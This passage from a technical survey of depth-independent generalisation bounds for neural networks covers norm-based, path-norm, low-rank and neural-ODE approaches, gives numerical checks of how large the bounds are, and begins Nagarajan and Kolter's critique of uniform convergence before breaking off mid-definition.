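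The ratio of a matrix's Frobenius norm to its spectral norm is at least 1, and it equals 1 only for rank-one matrices. Suppose the product of the layers' Frobenius norms is at most M and the product of their spectral norms is at least Γ. The product of the L ratios is then at most M/Γ, so at least one of the first k layers has a ratio of at most (M/Γ)^(1/k). With M/Γ = 10 and k = 500, this bound is 1.0046. Replacing that layer with the nearest rank-one matrix moves the output by at most 9.6% of the upper limit on the output's length, which is r times the product of the spectral norms.

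The replacement splits the network in two. The part before the single number is a network of at most k layers with one output. The part after it is a function of one variable, however many layers it has, and the norm caps limit its Lipschitz constant.

Functions of one variable with a limited Lipschitz constant form a small class. For a constant of 1, the proof places a grid of spacing ε on the interval from −R to R and approximates each function by one of about 3^(2R/ε) paths, which go up, go down or stay level at each step. Applying such functions to the output of the k-layer network therefore raises its complexity by little more than a factor of (log n)^(3/2).

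The proof is free to choose k. The k-layer network contributes about √(k/n) to the bound, and the error from the rank-one replacement contributes about √(log(M/Γ)/k). These are roughly equal when k is near √n, and each is then about n^(−1/4). For a loss with Lipschitz constant 1/γ, the complexity is at most a constant times

(Mr/γ) · min{ (log n)^(3/4) · √log(M/Γ) / n^(1/4), √(L/n) },

where log(M/Γ) counts as 1 if it is smaller than 1.

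If M and M/Γ stay below fixed limits as L grows, the first expression in the braces gives a bound that holds at every depth. However, it shrinks only as n^(−1/4), ignoring the logarithm, so halving it takes 16 times as many examples, compared with four times as many at the usual rate. For n = 50,000 and log(M/Γ) = 1, the first expression is 0.40, which is smaller than √(L/n) only for networks with more than about 8,000 layers.

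The lower limit Γ excludes few useful networks. If the product of the spectral norms is less than Γ, no output can have a norm greater than rΓ, so the network cannot classify anything with a large margin.

The rank-one argument also removes the covering bound's dependence on depth, but the bound then shrinks more slowly with the number of examples n, as n^(−1/8), so halving it takes 256 times as many examples.

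All these theorems require the caps to be fixed before training, but ordinary training sets no caps. The standard remedy is to apply the theorem to a series of classes, each with caps twice as large as the last, with the same kind of correction to δ as for a depth chosen after seeing the data. The trained network then gets the guarantee of the smallest class that contains it.

### Why spectral norms are not enough

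Capping each layer's spectral norm would admit many more networks than capping its Frobenius norm. However, Golowich and colleagues prove that the class of networks with H units per layer and spectral caps s₁, …, s_L has a complexity of at least order √H · r·s₁·…·s_L/√n. With 100 units per layer, this bound is ten times its value with one unit per layer.

The construction uses a diagonal matrix and inputs that each lie on one coordinate axis, so each diagonal entry affects only its own group of n/H examples. After seeing the random signs, we switch an entry on if the signs in its group add up to a positive number, and off otherwise. Making H separate choices fits the noise √H times as well as making one. The spectral norm stays the same however many entries are on, but the Frobenius norm grows by a factor of up to √H, so limiting the Frobenius norm cancels the gain. With more than one layer,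 the construction needs an activation function that outputs the largest coordinate, so it does not apply directly to ReLU networks.

Even Frobenius caps cannot remove the norm product from the bound. Suppose every input is the number r, and the network multiplies it by either M or −M, where M is the product of the layers' caps. Choosing the sign that agrees with the majority of the random signs gives a Rademacher complexity of about 0.8·Mr/√n.

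Spectral norms alone give a depth-free bound if the bound may depend on the number of input coordinates, d. A network's Lipschitz constant is at most the product K of its spectral norms, and the class of all functions with Lipschitz constant K has complexity of order rK/n^(1/d). For CIFAR-10 photographs, which have 3,072 coordinates, n^(1/d) is only 1.0035 at n = 50,000 training examples. The examples therefore reduce the bound by less than half a per cent, which makes it useless for images.

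### Adding up paths

A norm product can exaggerate the size of a network, because it multiplies the largest value from each layer even if no signal passes through all of them. The path norm multiplies the absolute values of the weights along each route from an input to the output, then adds the results. In a network with one input and two hidden units, for example, one unit might have an incoming weight of 10 and an outgoing weight of 0.1, and the other 0.1 and 10. The path norm is then 1 + 1 = 2. The largest incoming weight is 10 and the outgoing weights sum to 10.1, so the norm product is 101.

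In a ReLU network, dividing a unit's incoming weights by a positive number and multiplying its outgoing weights by the same number does not change any output. In the example, making all four weights equal to 1 reduces the norm product to 2 as well. Such rescaling does not change the path norm.

E, Ma and Wang adapted this idea to residual networks. At each layer, a path either takes the skip connection, which copies the layer's input forward, or goes through the correction and its ReLU. Their weighted path norm multiplies a path's contribution by 3 for every ReLU on it. A layer that computes h + U·ReLU(W·h) contributes the matrix I + 3|U||W|, where I is the identity matrix and the bars replace each entry by its absolute value. Huang and colleagues report that the resulting bound on the gap is of order 1/√n with no explicit dependence on L.

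The norm can still grow with depth. Suppose h is a single number. If |U||W| is 1/L in each layer, the layers together contribute a factor of (1 + 3/L)^L, which is 19.2 at 100 layers and approaches e³, or about 20.1, as L goes to infinity. If |U||W| is 1 in each layer, they contribute a factor of 4^L. The weighted path norm therefore gives a depth-uniform bound when the corrections shrink in proportion to 1/L, but not when they stay the same size as L grows.

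### Measuring the function instead of its weights

Many different settings of the weights compute the same function. In *Deep Neural Variation Spaces*, Nakhleh and Nowak define a norm on the function itself, using classes B₁, B₂, B₃ and so on that they build layer by layer:

- B₁ contains the functions w·x + b, with w and b inside fixed limits.
- B_L contains every sum v₁·ReLU(f₁) + … + v_K·ReLU(f_K) in which each f belongs to B_{L−1} and |v₁| + … + |v_K| is at most 1. It also contains the limits of such sums.

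The number of terms K has no limit, so the layers can be arbitrarily wide. The depth-L norm of a function f is the smallest factor by which one must scale B_L for it to contain f. For ReLU networks, this norm agrees with the smallest path norm among all depth-L networks that compute or approximate f.

Nakhleh and Nowak use the logarithm method to prove that the complexity of B_L is at most a constant times √((L·log 2 + log(d + 1))/n). For d = 3,072, the square root of the numerator rises from 3.9 at 10 layers to 26.5 at 1,000.

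The bound also covers networks whose squared weights sum to at most L, provided the first layer's weights stay inside the limits for B₁, because these networks belong to B_L. This restriction is more familiar, since weight decay, a common addition to the training loss, penalises the same sum. Under this restriction, the squared Frobenius norms of the layers average at most 1. If they average 4 instead, the theorem guarantees only that the function's norm is at most 2^L.

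Their theory extends to smooth activation functions, but for some of these the bound again grows exponentially with depth. GELU, which many language models use, has a Lipschitz constant of about 1.129, and the bound includes this constant raised to the power L − 1. At 100 layers that factor is about 165,000, although Nakhleh and Nowak describe the base as only slightly larger than one.

It is unclear whether the growth with √L is real. For the ReLU, each class contains the one before it, so B_L is at least as rich as B₂. The known lower bounds on the size of B_L, measured by covering numbers, all come from B₂ and do not increase with L.

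### Depth saturation in one dimension

Nakhleh and Nowak prove that every function of a single variable in B_L, at any depth L ≥ 2, is a function in B₂ multiplied by at most 2. Depth beyond two layers can therefore change the size of a ReLU function of one variable by a factor of up to 2, but it adds no new kinds of function.

The proof measures how much a function f bends on the interval from −1 to 1. If f is made of straight pieces, its total slope change is the sum of the absolute changes in slope at its kinks. The proof adds a term for each end of the interval, equal to the larger of |w| and |b|, where wx + b is the straight piece at that end. The resulting sum, I(f), is never smaller than the two-layer norm of f.

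Applying a ReLU never increases I(f). Where f crosses zero, the ReLU creates a kink as large as the slope of f. But it also flattens f wherever f is negative, which removes bends and end terms that add up to at least as much as the new kinks. For example, f(x) = x has no kinks and two end terms of 1, so I(f) = 2. ReLU(x) has one kink of size 1 at zero, an end term of 1 on the right and none on the left, so its total is also 2.

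Adding functions with coefficients whose absolute values sum to at most 1 cannot increase the largest I(f) either. Since I(f) is at most 2 for every function in B₁, both I(f) and the two-layer norm are at most 2 at every later layer.

The factor of 2 is the best possible. One example is a function that is 0 up to x = −1/2, rises with slope 0.01 until x = 1/2, and then falls with slope −0.98. The sizes of its slope changes add up to 1, and it belongs to B₂. The ReLU cuts off the negative part just after x = 1/2, which adds a kink of 0.98 and brings the total to 1.98.

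In one dimension, this gives a bound that shrinks as 1/√n and holds uniformly over depth, because the complexity of B_L is at most twice that of B₂. The general bound for d = 1 contains a factor that grows from 1.4 at two layers to 26 at 1,000, but saturation keeps this factor below 2.9 at every depth. Nearly all of the growth with √L in this case is therefore an artefact of the proof.

Saturation also explains why the repeated tent map has such a large norm. Shrinking the tent map to a sixth of its height puts it in B₂, but repeating the shrunken map ten times produces a single tent less than a hundred-thousandth as high as the original, instead of 512 full-height peaks. The oscillations come from stretching the signal at every layer, not from the ReLU alone.

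The theorem also restricts functions of many variables, because along any straight line a function in B_L behaves like a one-variable function in the corresponding class. If the inputs fill a ball of radius 1, the total slope change along any diameter is at most 2, whatever the depth. A cosine wave with m full cycles along the diameter can therefore have an amplitude of at most 1/(2πm²), which is 0.16 for one cycle and 0.0016 for ten. Many theorems on the advantages of depth use rapidly oscillating functions, and limiting this norm excludes such functions unless their amplitude is very small.

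### Layers of low rank

Ledent, Alves and Lei (2025), in *Generalization Bounds for Rank-sparse Neural Networks*, measure the size of a layer partly by its rank. They build on many earlier experiments and theorems showing that gradient-based training of deep networks tends to produce weight matrices of approximately low rank.

Linear networks suggest a reason. Suppose L matrices multiply to a matrix A with singular values t₁, t₂, …, the factors by which A stretches its principal directions. The smallest possible average of the L squared Frobenius norms is t₁^(2/L) + t₂^(2/L) + …. For singular values 4 and 1, this sum is 5 with two layers, 2.32 with ten and 2.03 with 100. As L grows, each non-zero term approaches 1, so the sum approaches the rank of A. Weight decay in a very deep linear network is therefore almost a penalty on rank.

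For linear networks whose layers have spectral norm 1, Ledent and colleagues prove a bound that stays finite as L goes to infinity. The number of examples needed is of order (C + d) times the rank of A, where C is the number of classes. A depth-free result is less surprising here than for ReLU networks, because a linear network of any depth computes a single matrix, but earlier bounds still grow with L in this case.

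For ReLU networks with L layers, H units per layer and weight matrices of rank q, bounds based on the size of the weights need about H·q·L² examples, compared with H²·L² for parameter counting. Ignoring constants and logarithms, with H = 100, q = 5 and n = 50,000 examples, the weight-based bound on the gap reaches 1 at ten layers, compared with three for parameter counting. The weight-based bound still grows in proportion to L.

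In exchange, the bound nearly eliminates the norm product. The proof separates the large singular values of each matrix from the small ones. It counts parameters for the large ones, since there are few of them, and uses norms for the small ones. The balance between the two methods depends on a number p between 0 and 2, which can be chosen for each layer after training. The number of examples the bound requires scales with the product of spectral norms raised to the power 2p/(p + 2). With p = 0.1 in every layer, a product of 2¹⁰⁰ contributes a factor of only about 740, and with p = 0 it contributes only logarithmic factors.

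A bound based on Frobenius norms can be much worse for the same networks. Ledent and colleagues point out that if each layer has rank q, spectral norm 1 and equal non-zero singular values, such a bound requires about q^L examples. For q = 5 and ten layers, that is 9.8 million, compared with 50,000 for the rank-based bound at a width of 100. Bounds for low-rank layers can still grow exponentially with depth. Another recent one contains a factor C₁^L, and Ledent and colleagues estimate that C₁ is at least 11.

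### Whether a safe class keeps the benefits of depth

The main objection to norm-based bounds is that the norm product can grow exponentially with depth. Golowich and colleagues concede that a Frobenius norm of 2 in every layer brings back a factor of 2^L, and they call their assumption "quite restrictive in practice". Even their √L bound exceeds 1 at six layers when every layer has this norm, r = 1 and n = 50,000. The norm product stays below 10 over 1,000 layers only if the geometric mean of the layers' Frobenius norms is at most 1.0023.

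This restriction also limits how much information the layers can carry. A layer that stretches two directions equally has a Frobenius norm at least √2 times its spectral norm, so if M/Γ is at most 10, no more than six layers can do this at any depth. The theorem on linear networks similarly implies that copying two numbers through 100 linear layers requires a Frobenius norm product of at least 2⁵⁰, or about 10¹⁵. Under a fixed cap on the product, most layers of a very deep network must come close to passing on a single number. The rank-one argument depends on this, so the condition that makes the bound independent of depth also rules out most of what the extra layers could do.

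The path norm is less restrictive in this respect. It uses row sums, and a layer that copies 100 numbers has a largest row sum of 1. B_L therefore includes networks that carry many numbers through all their layers. In one dimension such networks gain at most a factor of 2 from depth, but in higher dimensions a third layer makes a real difference. Nakhleh and Nowak give the example of pyramid functions, such as

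f(x) = ReLU( a − |x₁ − c₁| − … − |x_d − c_d| ).

These functions belong to B₃ for suitable a and c. When d is greater than 1, no enlargement of B₂ contains them, so their two-layer norm is infinite.

Nobody knows whether a fourth layer adds any function that three layers cannot produce at the same norm. Nakhleh and Nowak conjecture that in one dimension the classes stop growing at L = 3. They also prove that, in any dimension, if the ReLU classes at two consecutive depths are equal, all deeper classes are equal to them too.

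These classes do not limit width, so they do not reflect the fact that deeper networks can represent functions such as the repeated tent map with fewer units.

If the classes stop growing at some depth L₀, the complexity of B_{L₀} gives a bound that holds at every depth, with rate 1/√n. Layers after L₀ would add no new functions within the norm limit, although they might reduce the number of units needed. If the classes keep growing, depth remains useful under this norm, but it is an open question whether their complexity stays below a fixed limit.

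## The case for treating a deep residual network as a differential equation

A residual network with a step size of T/L can approach the solution of a differential equation as its depth L grows. Several theorists have used this connection to bound the generalisation gap by a value that does not depend on depth.

### From layers to an equation

Let h_l be the state after l layers. Rearranging the residual layer that Huang and colleagues study gives

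(h_{l+1} − h_l) / (T/L) = W_l·σ(V_l·h_l + b_l) + c_l.

Suppose each layer takes a time of T/L, so that layer l acts at time t = lT/L and the whole network takes a time of T at any depth. The left-hand side is then the change in h per unit of time, and it becomes a derivative as L goes to infinity. If the weights also approach functions of time, the network approaches the neural ODE

dh/dt = W(t)·σ(V(t)·h + b(t)) + c(t), for t from 0 to T.

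The input determines h(0), and the output is h(T). Conversely, solving this equation with Euler's method, which follows the current slope for a short time and then recomputes it, produces a residual network with one layer per step.

For example, the equation dh/dt = 2t·h multiplies its starting value by e, or about 2.718, between t = 0 and t = 1. A network whose weights are the values of 2t at the times l/L multiplies its input by 2.33 with 10 layers, 2.67 with 100 and 2.71 with 1,000. Step sizes other than 1/L can lead to a different kind of limit, or to none.

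### Why convergence for fixed weights is not enough

This kind of convergence concerns one choice of weight functions, sampled more and more finely. Training can produce quite different weights at each depth, and a uniform bound has to cover all of them. Suppose a class contains weight settings numbered 1, 2, 3, ..., and setting k has a gap of 90 percentage points at depth k and no gap at any other depth. Each setting's gap goes to zero as the network gets deeper, but the largest gap in the class stays at 90 points.

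The weights may also fail to approach any function of time. *Deep Limits of Residual Neural Networks* (Thorpe and van Gennip, 2018) studies the layer h + (1/L)·σ(K·h + b). If h has a single coordinate, σ is the ReLU, b is zero, and K alternates between +1 and −1 from layer to layer, then positive states grow only in the layers with K = +1, and negative states shrink towards zero only in the layers with K = −1. As L grows, the outputs converge to those of dh/dt = |h|/2. No choice of K(t) and b(t) makes ReLU(K(t)·h + b(t)) equal to |h|/2 for all h, because the ReLU expression is monotonic in h at any given time.

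Thorpe and van Gennip exclude such oscillations by adding a penalty to the training loss. Its main part is L times the sum of the squared differences between the weights of neighbouring layers. At 100 layers, this part is 39,600 for the alternating weights and 0.99 for weights that rise steadily from 0 to about 1. It is zero for constant weights, however large they are, so Thorpe and van Gennip also penalise the size of the first layer's weights.

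The penalties make the weights compact, meaning that any sequence of networks of increasing depth whose penalties stay below a fixed limit has a subsequence whose weights converge to functions of time. Thorpe and van Gennip use this to prove their main theorem, that the minimum of the training objective converges to the minimum for the differential equation. A subsequence of the minimising weights also converges to weight functions that are optimal for the equation. They conjecture that the error shrinks as 1/L but do not prove a rate.

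This theorem applies to exact minimisers of a penalised cost, which ordinary training may not find. It also takes the training examples as given. If the trained networks converge, so does their generalisation gap, but the theorem does not show how large the limit is.

Prieur, Lazar and Robu (2025), in *A Unified Representation of Neural Networks Architectures*, replace the penalty with two conditions on the weights. The weights stay within the same bound however deep the network is, and layers close together in time have similar weights, with a degree of similarity that does not depend on the network's depth. These conditions guarantee that a subsequence of the networks converges to a neural ODE, although Prieur and colleagues state that the whole sequence does. For example, networks whose weights are all +1 when the depth is even and all −1 when it is odd meet both conditions, but the even-depth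 and odd-depth networks have different limits. Prieur and colleagues note that their result, which holds for given weights, is weaker than convergence of the trained weights.

### Counting smooth weight functions

A quantitative version of compactness does bound the gap. For any distance ε, every weight function in a compact class lies within ε of some function on a finite list, so the counting argument for finite classes applies. Marion (2023) used this in *Generalization bounds for neural ordinary differential equations and deep residual networks* to prove what he describes as the first generalisation bound for neural ODEs in supervised learning, along with a bound for residual networks.

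Marion's layer is h + (1/L)·W·σ(h), so T = 1. The class consists of networks in which the absolute values of the entries in each layer's matrix sum to at most R, and no entry changes by more than K/L from one layer to the next. Each entry therefore changes over time at a rate of at most K, regardless of the number of layers.

The proof approximates each entry by a path that rises or falls with slope K on every short interval of length ε/(2K). With R = K = 1 and ε = 0.1, about 168 million such paths are enough for one entry, whether the network has 10 layers or a million. For the whole network, the logarithm of the number of combinations of paths needed grows roughly as H⁴K/ε, where H is the number of coordinates in the state. The proof also shows that changing the weights by ε changes the output by at most a constant times ε. This constant does not depend on the depth L, because each layer's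 change is multiplied by 1/L.

The resulting bound on the gap is

A·(H + 1)·√( log(RHn)/n ) + A·H²·√K / n^(1/4) + A·√( log(1/δ)/n ).

The constant A depends on R, the activation function, the loss, and the size of the inputs and labels. Depth does not appear, but the middle term shrinks only as n^(−1/4). Marion attributes this slow rate to the weight functions forming an infinite-dimensional set.

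The rate also depends on the choice of ε in the proof. Apart from constants and logarithms, the proof bounds the gap by ε + √(K/(εn)) and then sets ε = 1/√n, which makes the second term of order n^(−1/4). Setting ε = n^(−1/3) instead makes both terms of order n^(−1/3). Chaining, a standard technique that combines lists at many values of ε, would improve the rate to 1/√n, because the integral of 1/√ε from 0 to 1 is finite.

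A more serious limitation is the condition on neighbouring layers. Networks usually start training with independent random weights, and two independent weights with standard deviation 1/8 differ by about 0.14 on average, however deep the network is. To keep such differences within K/L, K must be at least 0.14·L, or 140 at 1,000 layers. The factor √K then grows like √L, as Marion acknowledges. He suggests drawing the initial weights from smooth random functions of l/L instead.

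Marion shows that the covering bound of Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky already gives √(L/n) for these residual networks, without any condition on neighbouring layers. The depth-free bound of Golowich, Rakhlin and Shamir is too large to be useful here because it grows with the product of the layers' Frobenius norms. A residual layer with a small step is close to the identity matrix, so with 64 coordinates and 100 layers that product is around 8¹⁰⁰, or 10⁹⁰. Their bound suits layers that are nearly rank one, unlike the near-identity layers that suit the differential-equation approach.

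### A growth factor of 1 + c/L

Huang and colleagues track the Rademacher complexity through the network one layer at a time instead of using the list of weight functions. Their network starts with h₀ = σ(U·x + a), where x is the input. They assume that the absolute values in each row of the matrices U, V_l and W_l sum to at most B, and that no entry of the bias vectors exceeds B. They do not restrict how the weights differ between layers.

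Let R_l be the complexity of one coordinate of the state after l layers, with an absolute value around the signed sum as in the peeling argument. The choice of coordinate does not matter. Swapping two coordinates and the matching rows and columns of the weights gives another network in the class, so all coordinates produce the same set of functions. Let Lip be the Lipschitz constant of σ, and assume σ(0) = 0. One layer then has the following effect on R_l.

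1. The new coordinate is the old one plus T/L times a correction. The complexity of a sum is at most the sum of the complexities, so R_{l+1} is at most R_l plus T/L times the complexity of the correction.
2. The correction contains a bias of at most B, which contributes at most B/√n. The rest is a row of W multiplied by the vector σ(z), where z = V·h + b. The best choice of row puts its whole allowance B on one unit, which leaves B times the complexity of σ(z) for that unit.
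3. Removing σ costs a factor of Lip, and the absolute value costs a factor of 2, just as in the peeling argument.
4. One coordinate of z is a row of V multiplied by h, plus a bias. Its complexity is at most B·R_l + B/√n, by the reasoning of step 2.

Together these steps give

R_{l+1} ≤ (1 + 2(T/L)·Lip·B²)·R_l + (T/L)·B·(1 + 2·Lip·B)/√n.

Peeling a plain network multiplies the complexity by 2 at every layer, which gives a factor of 2^L. In a residual network, the skip connection passes on the old complexity unchanged, and the 2 multiplies only the correction, which is scaled by the small factor T/L.

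Since 1 + x is never greater than eˣ, the product of the growth factors over L layers is at most exp(2T·Lip·B²) for every L. With T = 6 and B = Lip = 1, the product is about 2,700 at 10 layers, 84,000 at 100 and 152,000 at 1,000, and it never exceeds e¹², or about 163,000. The L additions on the right-hand side are each of order 1/L, so their total also stays bounded. A discrete form of Grönwall's inequality, a standard tool for differential equations, combines the two effects:

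R_L ≤ ( R₀ + T·B·(1 + 2·Lip·B)/√n ) · exp(2T·Lip·B²).

Huang and colleagues define the complexity without the absolute value. Their version of step 4 then treats a coordinate and its negative as equally available, which is wrong for ReLU outputs because they are never negative. Keeping the absolute value throughout repairs the argument, leaves the growth factor unchanged, and at most doubles their estimate of R₀.

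### The theorems for finite and infinite depth

To turn the recursion into a bound on the gap, Huang and colleagues use a contraction inequality for functions with several outputs, which adds up the complexities of all H coordinates. Let κ be the Lipschitz constant of the loss, r a limit on the size of the inputs and labels, and d the number of input coordinates. With probability at least 1 − δ, every L-layer network in the class has a gap of at most

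2√2 · H·κ·B · M/√n + 4m·√( 2·log(4/δ)/n ) − (activation term),

where m is the largest possible loss and

M = ( Lip·r·√(2·log(2d)) + 1 + T·(1 + 2·Lip·B) ) · exp(2T·Lip·B²).

Dropping the activation term, which is never negative, leaves a bound that is uniform in depth and shrinks as 1/√n. For some losses, κ and m implicitly contain a further exponential factor. The squared error, for example, gets steeper as the outputs grow, and the outputs can be of order exp(T·Lip·B²).

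The activation term comes from activation functions that are flat around zero. For example, soft thresholding at 0.5 maps numbers between −0.5 and 0.5 to 0 and moves all others 0.5 closer to zero. The inputs 2 and −1 are 3 apart, but their outputs, 1.5 and −0.5, are only 2 apart. Functions whose values lie on opposite sides of the flat zone therefore end up closer together than the Lipschitz constant alone implies, and the proof subtracts the difference.

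How often this happens depends on the data and the class. The theorem represents it by a constant C between 0 and a stated maximum. Huang and colleagues concede that C is hard to compute. Since C may be 0, the theorem does not guarantee any reduction. The term also vanishes for ReLU, leaky ReLU and tanh, none of which is flat on both sides of zero.

The continuous-time theorem has the same leading term and covers the output h(T) of the neural ODE. However, it places stronger conditions on the weights, which must be continuous functions of time with a bounded integral of their squared rate of change. This is still a weaker condition than Marion's limit on the slope, because it allows brief steep changes.

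The difference between the two theorems comes from their proofs. The recursion uses the limits on each layer's weights separately, without comparing neighbouring layers, so bounded weights are enough at any finite depth. The differential equation has no layers, so Huang and colleagues approximate each solution with a network whose weights are the values of W(t), V(t), b(t) and c(t) at the times lT/L. The extra condition limits the change in the weights between consecutive sampling times to order √(T/L), so the network's output is within order √(T/L) of the solution. Letting L go to infinity removes this error and leaves the bound for networks.

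Sampling can fail badly for weights that are merely bounded. Suppose a weight is +1 whenever t is a rational multiple of T and −1 at all other times. Every network samples only the value +1, but the rational multiples of T have total length zero, so the solution of the differential equation depends only on the value −1.

Averaging each weight over the interval between two sampling times would avoid the problem. The averages stay within the same limit B, and for any bounded, measurable weight functions the outputs of the averaged networks converge to the solution, so every solution is a limit of networks in the class. For any draw of random signs, no solution can therefore have a larger signed sum than the networks can reach in the limit, so the complexity bound also applies to the solutions. The outputs only need to converge for each weight function separately, because the bound for the networks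 holds at every depth. The result therefore holds without the regularity condition, which is needed only when the proof samples the weights at single times.

### Repeated layers, time series and fixed vector fields

If all layers share the same weights, Marion's K is 0 and the n^(−1/4) term disappears. The remaining bound shrinks as 1/√n, apart from a logarithm, for both the repeated-layer network and its differential equation. The faster rate is less surprising here than in the general case because only H² numbers describe the network. The theorems of Huang and colleagues also cover shared weights, and their bounds have no logarithm.

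*On the Generalization and Approximation Capacities of Neural Controlled Differential Equations* (Bleistein and Guilloux, 2023) studies a related model for time series, such as a patient's measurements over several months. At each new observation, the model adds G(h) multiplied by the change in the data since the previous observation, where G is the same small neural network at every step. The model is therefore a residual network with repeated layers in which the data determine the step sizes. The number of steps is the number of observations, and a limit on how fast the data can change plays the role of T.

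Huang and colleagues report that the bound of Bleistein and Guilloux shrinks as √(log n)/√n. It allows any number of steps if the gaps between observations shrink fast enough as the number of observations increases, but not an arbitrarily deep G. If G has q layers with Frobenius norms of at most 2 and an activation with Lipschitz constant 1, and the data change at a rate of at most 1, the limit on the output contains the factor exp(2^q). This is about 3,000 for q = 3 and 6 × 10²⁷ for q = 6. Bleistein and Guilloux note that q is usually less than 3 in practice and suggest setting the norms to 1 for deeper networks.

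Hanson and Raginsky (2024), in *Rademacher Complexity of Neural ODEs via Chen-Fliess Series*, take a different approach and rewrite the differential equation as an infinitely wide network with a single layer. Their equation is

dx/dt = u₁(t)·g₁(x) + … + u_m(t)·g_m(x).

The functions g₁, …, g_m, called vector fields, are fixed in advance, and training adjusts only the coefficients u₁(t), …, u_m(t). The output is a fixed linear function of x(T).

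Integrating the equation once expresses the output in terms of the vector fields along the solution. Repeatedly substituting the equation into the result replaces the solution with its starting point and turns the output into an infinite sum. Each term is a feature of the input, computed from the vector fields and their derivatives, multiplied by a repeated integral of the coefficients. If the coefficients never exceed M in absolute value, a term with k integrals has weight at most (MT)^k/k!, and there are m^k such terms.

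The features do not depend on what training chooses, so their signed sums are of order √n, as for any fixed function. If Λ_k is the largest value of any feature with k integrals, the complexity is at most

(1/√n) · [ Λ₀ + mMT·Λ₁ + (mMT)²·Λ₂/2! + (mMT)³·Λ₃/3! + … ].

This bound does not require regularity in time either, because the coefficients need only be bounded and measurable. When each vector field multiplies x by a matrix with spectral norm at most a, and the inputs have length at most r, the sum equals r·exp(mMTa).

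Hanson and Raginsky's approach has two main restrictions. The series can diverge if T is too long, depending on the vector fields. The approach also requires repeated differentiation, which rules out the ReLU because of its kink at zero. The exponential factor does not involve depth, but it can still be very large. If each entry of a 64 × 64 matrix has its own coefficient of at most 0.1, then m = 4,096, and with a = T = 1 the factor is e⁴¹⁰, or about 10¹⁷⁸.

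### How large the depth-uniform bound is

The leading term can be vacuous even for a very narrow network. Suppose T = 6, B = Lip = 1, the data bound r and the loss constant κ are both 1, and n = 50,000. The inputs have 3,072 coordinates, like CIFAR-10 photographs, and the network has ten outputs. The theorem does not distinguish between outputs and coordinates of the state, so H is also 10, which is extremely narrow for an image classifier.

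The bracket in M is then 4.18 + 1 + 18 = 23.2, and multiplying it by e¹² gives about 3.8 million. Since 2√2·H·κ·B is 28.3 and √n is 224, the leading term of the bound is about 480,000, although the error rate it bounds cannot exceed 1. Reducing the leading term to 1 would take about 10¹⁶ training examples. Doubling the estimate of R₀ raises the term to 580,000, and even the largest activation term that the theorem permits would reduce it by less than half.

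The result depends mainly on T·B². With T = 1 and everything else unchanged, the leading term is 7.6, and it falls below 1 only when T is less than about 0.17. Marion's bound is larger in a comparable case. It is about 590 for ten coordinates and n = 50,000 when K, R, the loss constant, the activation's Lipschitz constant, and the limits on inputs and labels all equal 1. Almost all of this comes from the n^(−1/4) term.

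Setting B = 1 is also generous, because B limits the sum of the absolute values in a row and so tends to grow with the network's width. Suppose each row has 64 random weights with standard deviation 1/8, a common choice because it keeps a layer's output roughly the same size as its input. The average absolute value of a weight is then about 0.1, so the absolute values in a row sum to about 6.4. With T = 6, the factor exp(2T·B²) is about e⁴⁸⁹, or 10²¹². The true B is larger still, because it must be at least as large as the largest row sum in any layer.

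A row of H weights with standard deviation 1/√H has a sum of about 0.8·√H, so B² is proportional to the width and the bound grows exponentially with width. At 256 units, the factor is about 10⁸⁴⁹. By comparison, the spectral norm of these random matrices stays close to 2 at any large width. Marion's constant is even more sensitive to width, because R sums over the whole matrix. For 64 × 64 random weights, R is about 409, and A contains a factor of roughly e^(2R), or 10³⁵⁵. The corresponding factor for Huang and colleagues at T = 1 is 10³⁵.

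A better proof could reduce the exponent, but it could not remove the exponential for this class. With the ReLU, a network that uses a single coordinate and sets V and W to B in every layer multiplies a positive number by (1 + T·B²/L)^L, which approaches exp(T·B²) as L grows. The class therefore contains a network whose output is always close to B·exp(T·B²) and another whose output is always 0. Choosing between these two after seeing the random signs gives a complexity of about 0.4·B·exp(T·B²)/√n. For T = 6 and B = 1, that is 0.7 at n = 50,000, while the published upper bound on the same complexity is about 17,000. For T = 6 and B = 6.4, the factor exp(T·B²) is about 10¹⁰⁶.

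## The case against uniform convergence

The norm-based bounds and the differential-equation bounds both hold for every network in a class at once. In *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, Nagarajan and Kolter (2019) question whether any bound of this kind can explain generalisation in overparameterised networks, which have far more weights than training examples. In their experiment, published bounds get worse as the training set grows. They also give examples in which even the tightest uniform bound is almost vacuous.

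### Bounds that grow with the training set

A bound that explains generalisation should shrink at about the same rate as the test error as the number of training examples, n, grows. Nagarajan and Kolter checked this on MNIST, a collection of images of handwritten digits. They trained networks with 5 layers of 1,024 units by stochastic gradient descent, adjusting the weights after each example. They stopped training once the network classified 99% of its training examples correctly with a margin of at least 10, so that runs with different n fitted their samples equally well.

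The test error fell as n^(−0.43), where n is the number of training examples. The bounds of Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky and of Neyshabur, Bhojanapalli and Srebro, which contain the product of the layers' spectral norms, grew at least as fast as n^0.68. At these rates, 16 times as much data cuts the test error to about 30% of its earlier value but makes the bounds at least 6.6 times as large.

The bounds grow with the training set size n because they depend on the weights. The product of spectral norms rose roughly in proportion to n, and the distance of the trained weights from their starting values rose at least as fast as n^0.4, so dividing by √n could not offset the growth. Measuring distance from a better reference point would not help, because two networks with the same starting weights but different training samples also ended up further apart as n grew. A bound based on parameter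 counting avoids this growth, since the number of weights does not depend on n, but it is of order LH/√n, which is about 21 for this network at n = 60,000.

The result depends on how the network is trained.

| Network | Test error | Norm-based bounds |
|---|---|---|
| 5 layers, batch size 1 | n^(−0.43) | n^0.68 |
| 5 layers, batch size 32 | n^(−0.44) | n^(−0.23) |
| One hidden layer of 50,000 units | n^(−0.35) | n^(−0.066) |

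Larger batches improved the bounds, perhaps by making the updates less noisy, but the bounds' decay exponent was still only about half that of the error. At n = 16,384, increasing the batch size lowered the bounds by a factor of about 100, while the test error rose slightly.

Nagarajan and Kolter also report that the bounds scale better with n in shallower networks. The last row of the table does not isolate the effect of depth, because that network is also much wider. The product of the layers' spectral norms is a plausible reason for the effect. If each norm grew as n^0.2, the product would grow as n with five layers and as n² with ten.

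### The smallest class a bound can use

These failures might be the fault of particular bounds, and a smaller hypothesis class might give a better one. Nagarajan and Kolter therefore define the tightest algorithm-dependent uniform convergence bound, which uses the smallest class that still covers the trained network:

1. Choose a collection of training samples with total probability at least 1 − δ. This allows us to discard some unlucky samples.
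2. Train on every sample in the collection, and put only the resulting networks in the class.
3. Find the largest absolute difference between expected loss and average loss on a sample, over all networks in the class and all samples in the collection.
4. Choose the collection that makes this largest difference as small as possible.

Step 3 pairs each network with every sample in the collection, including those it was not trained on. We may discard unlucky samples, but the discarded set must be the same for every network.

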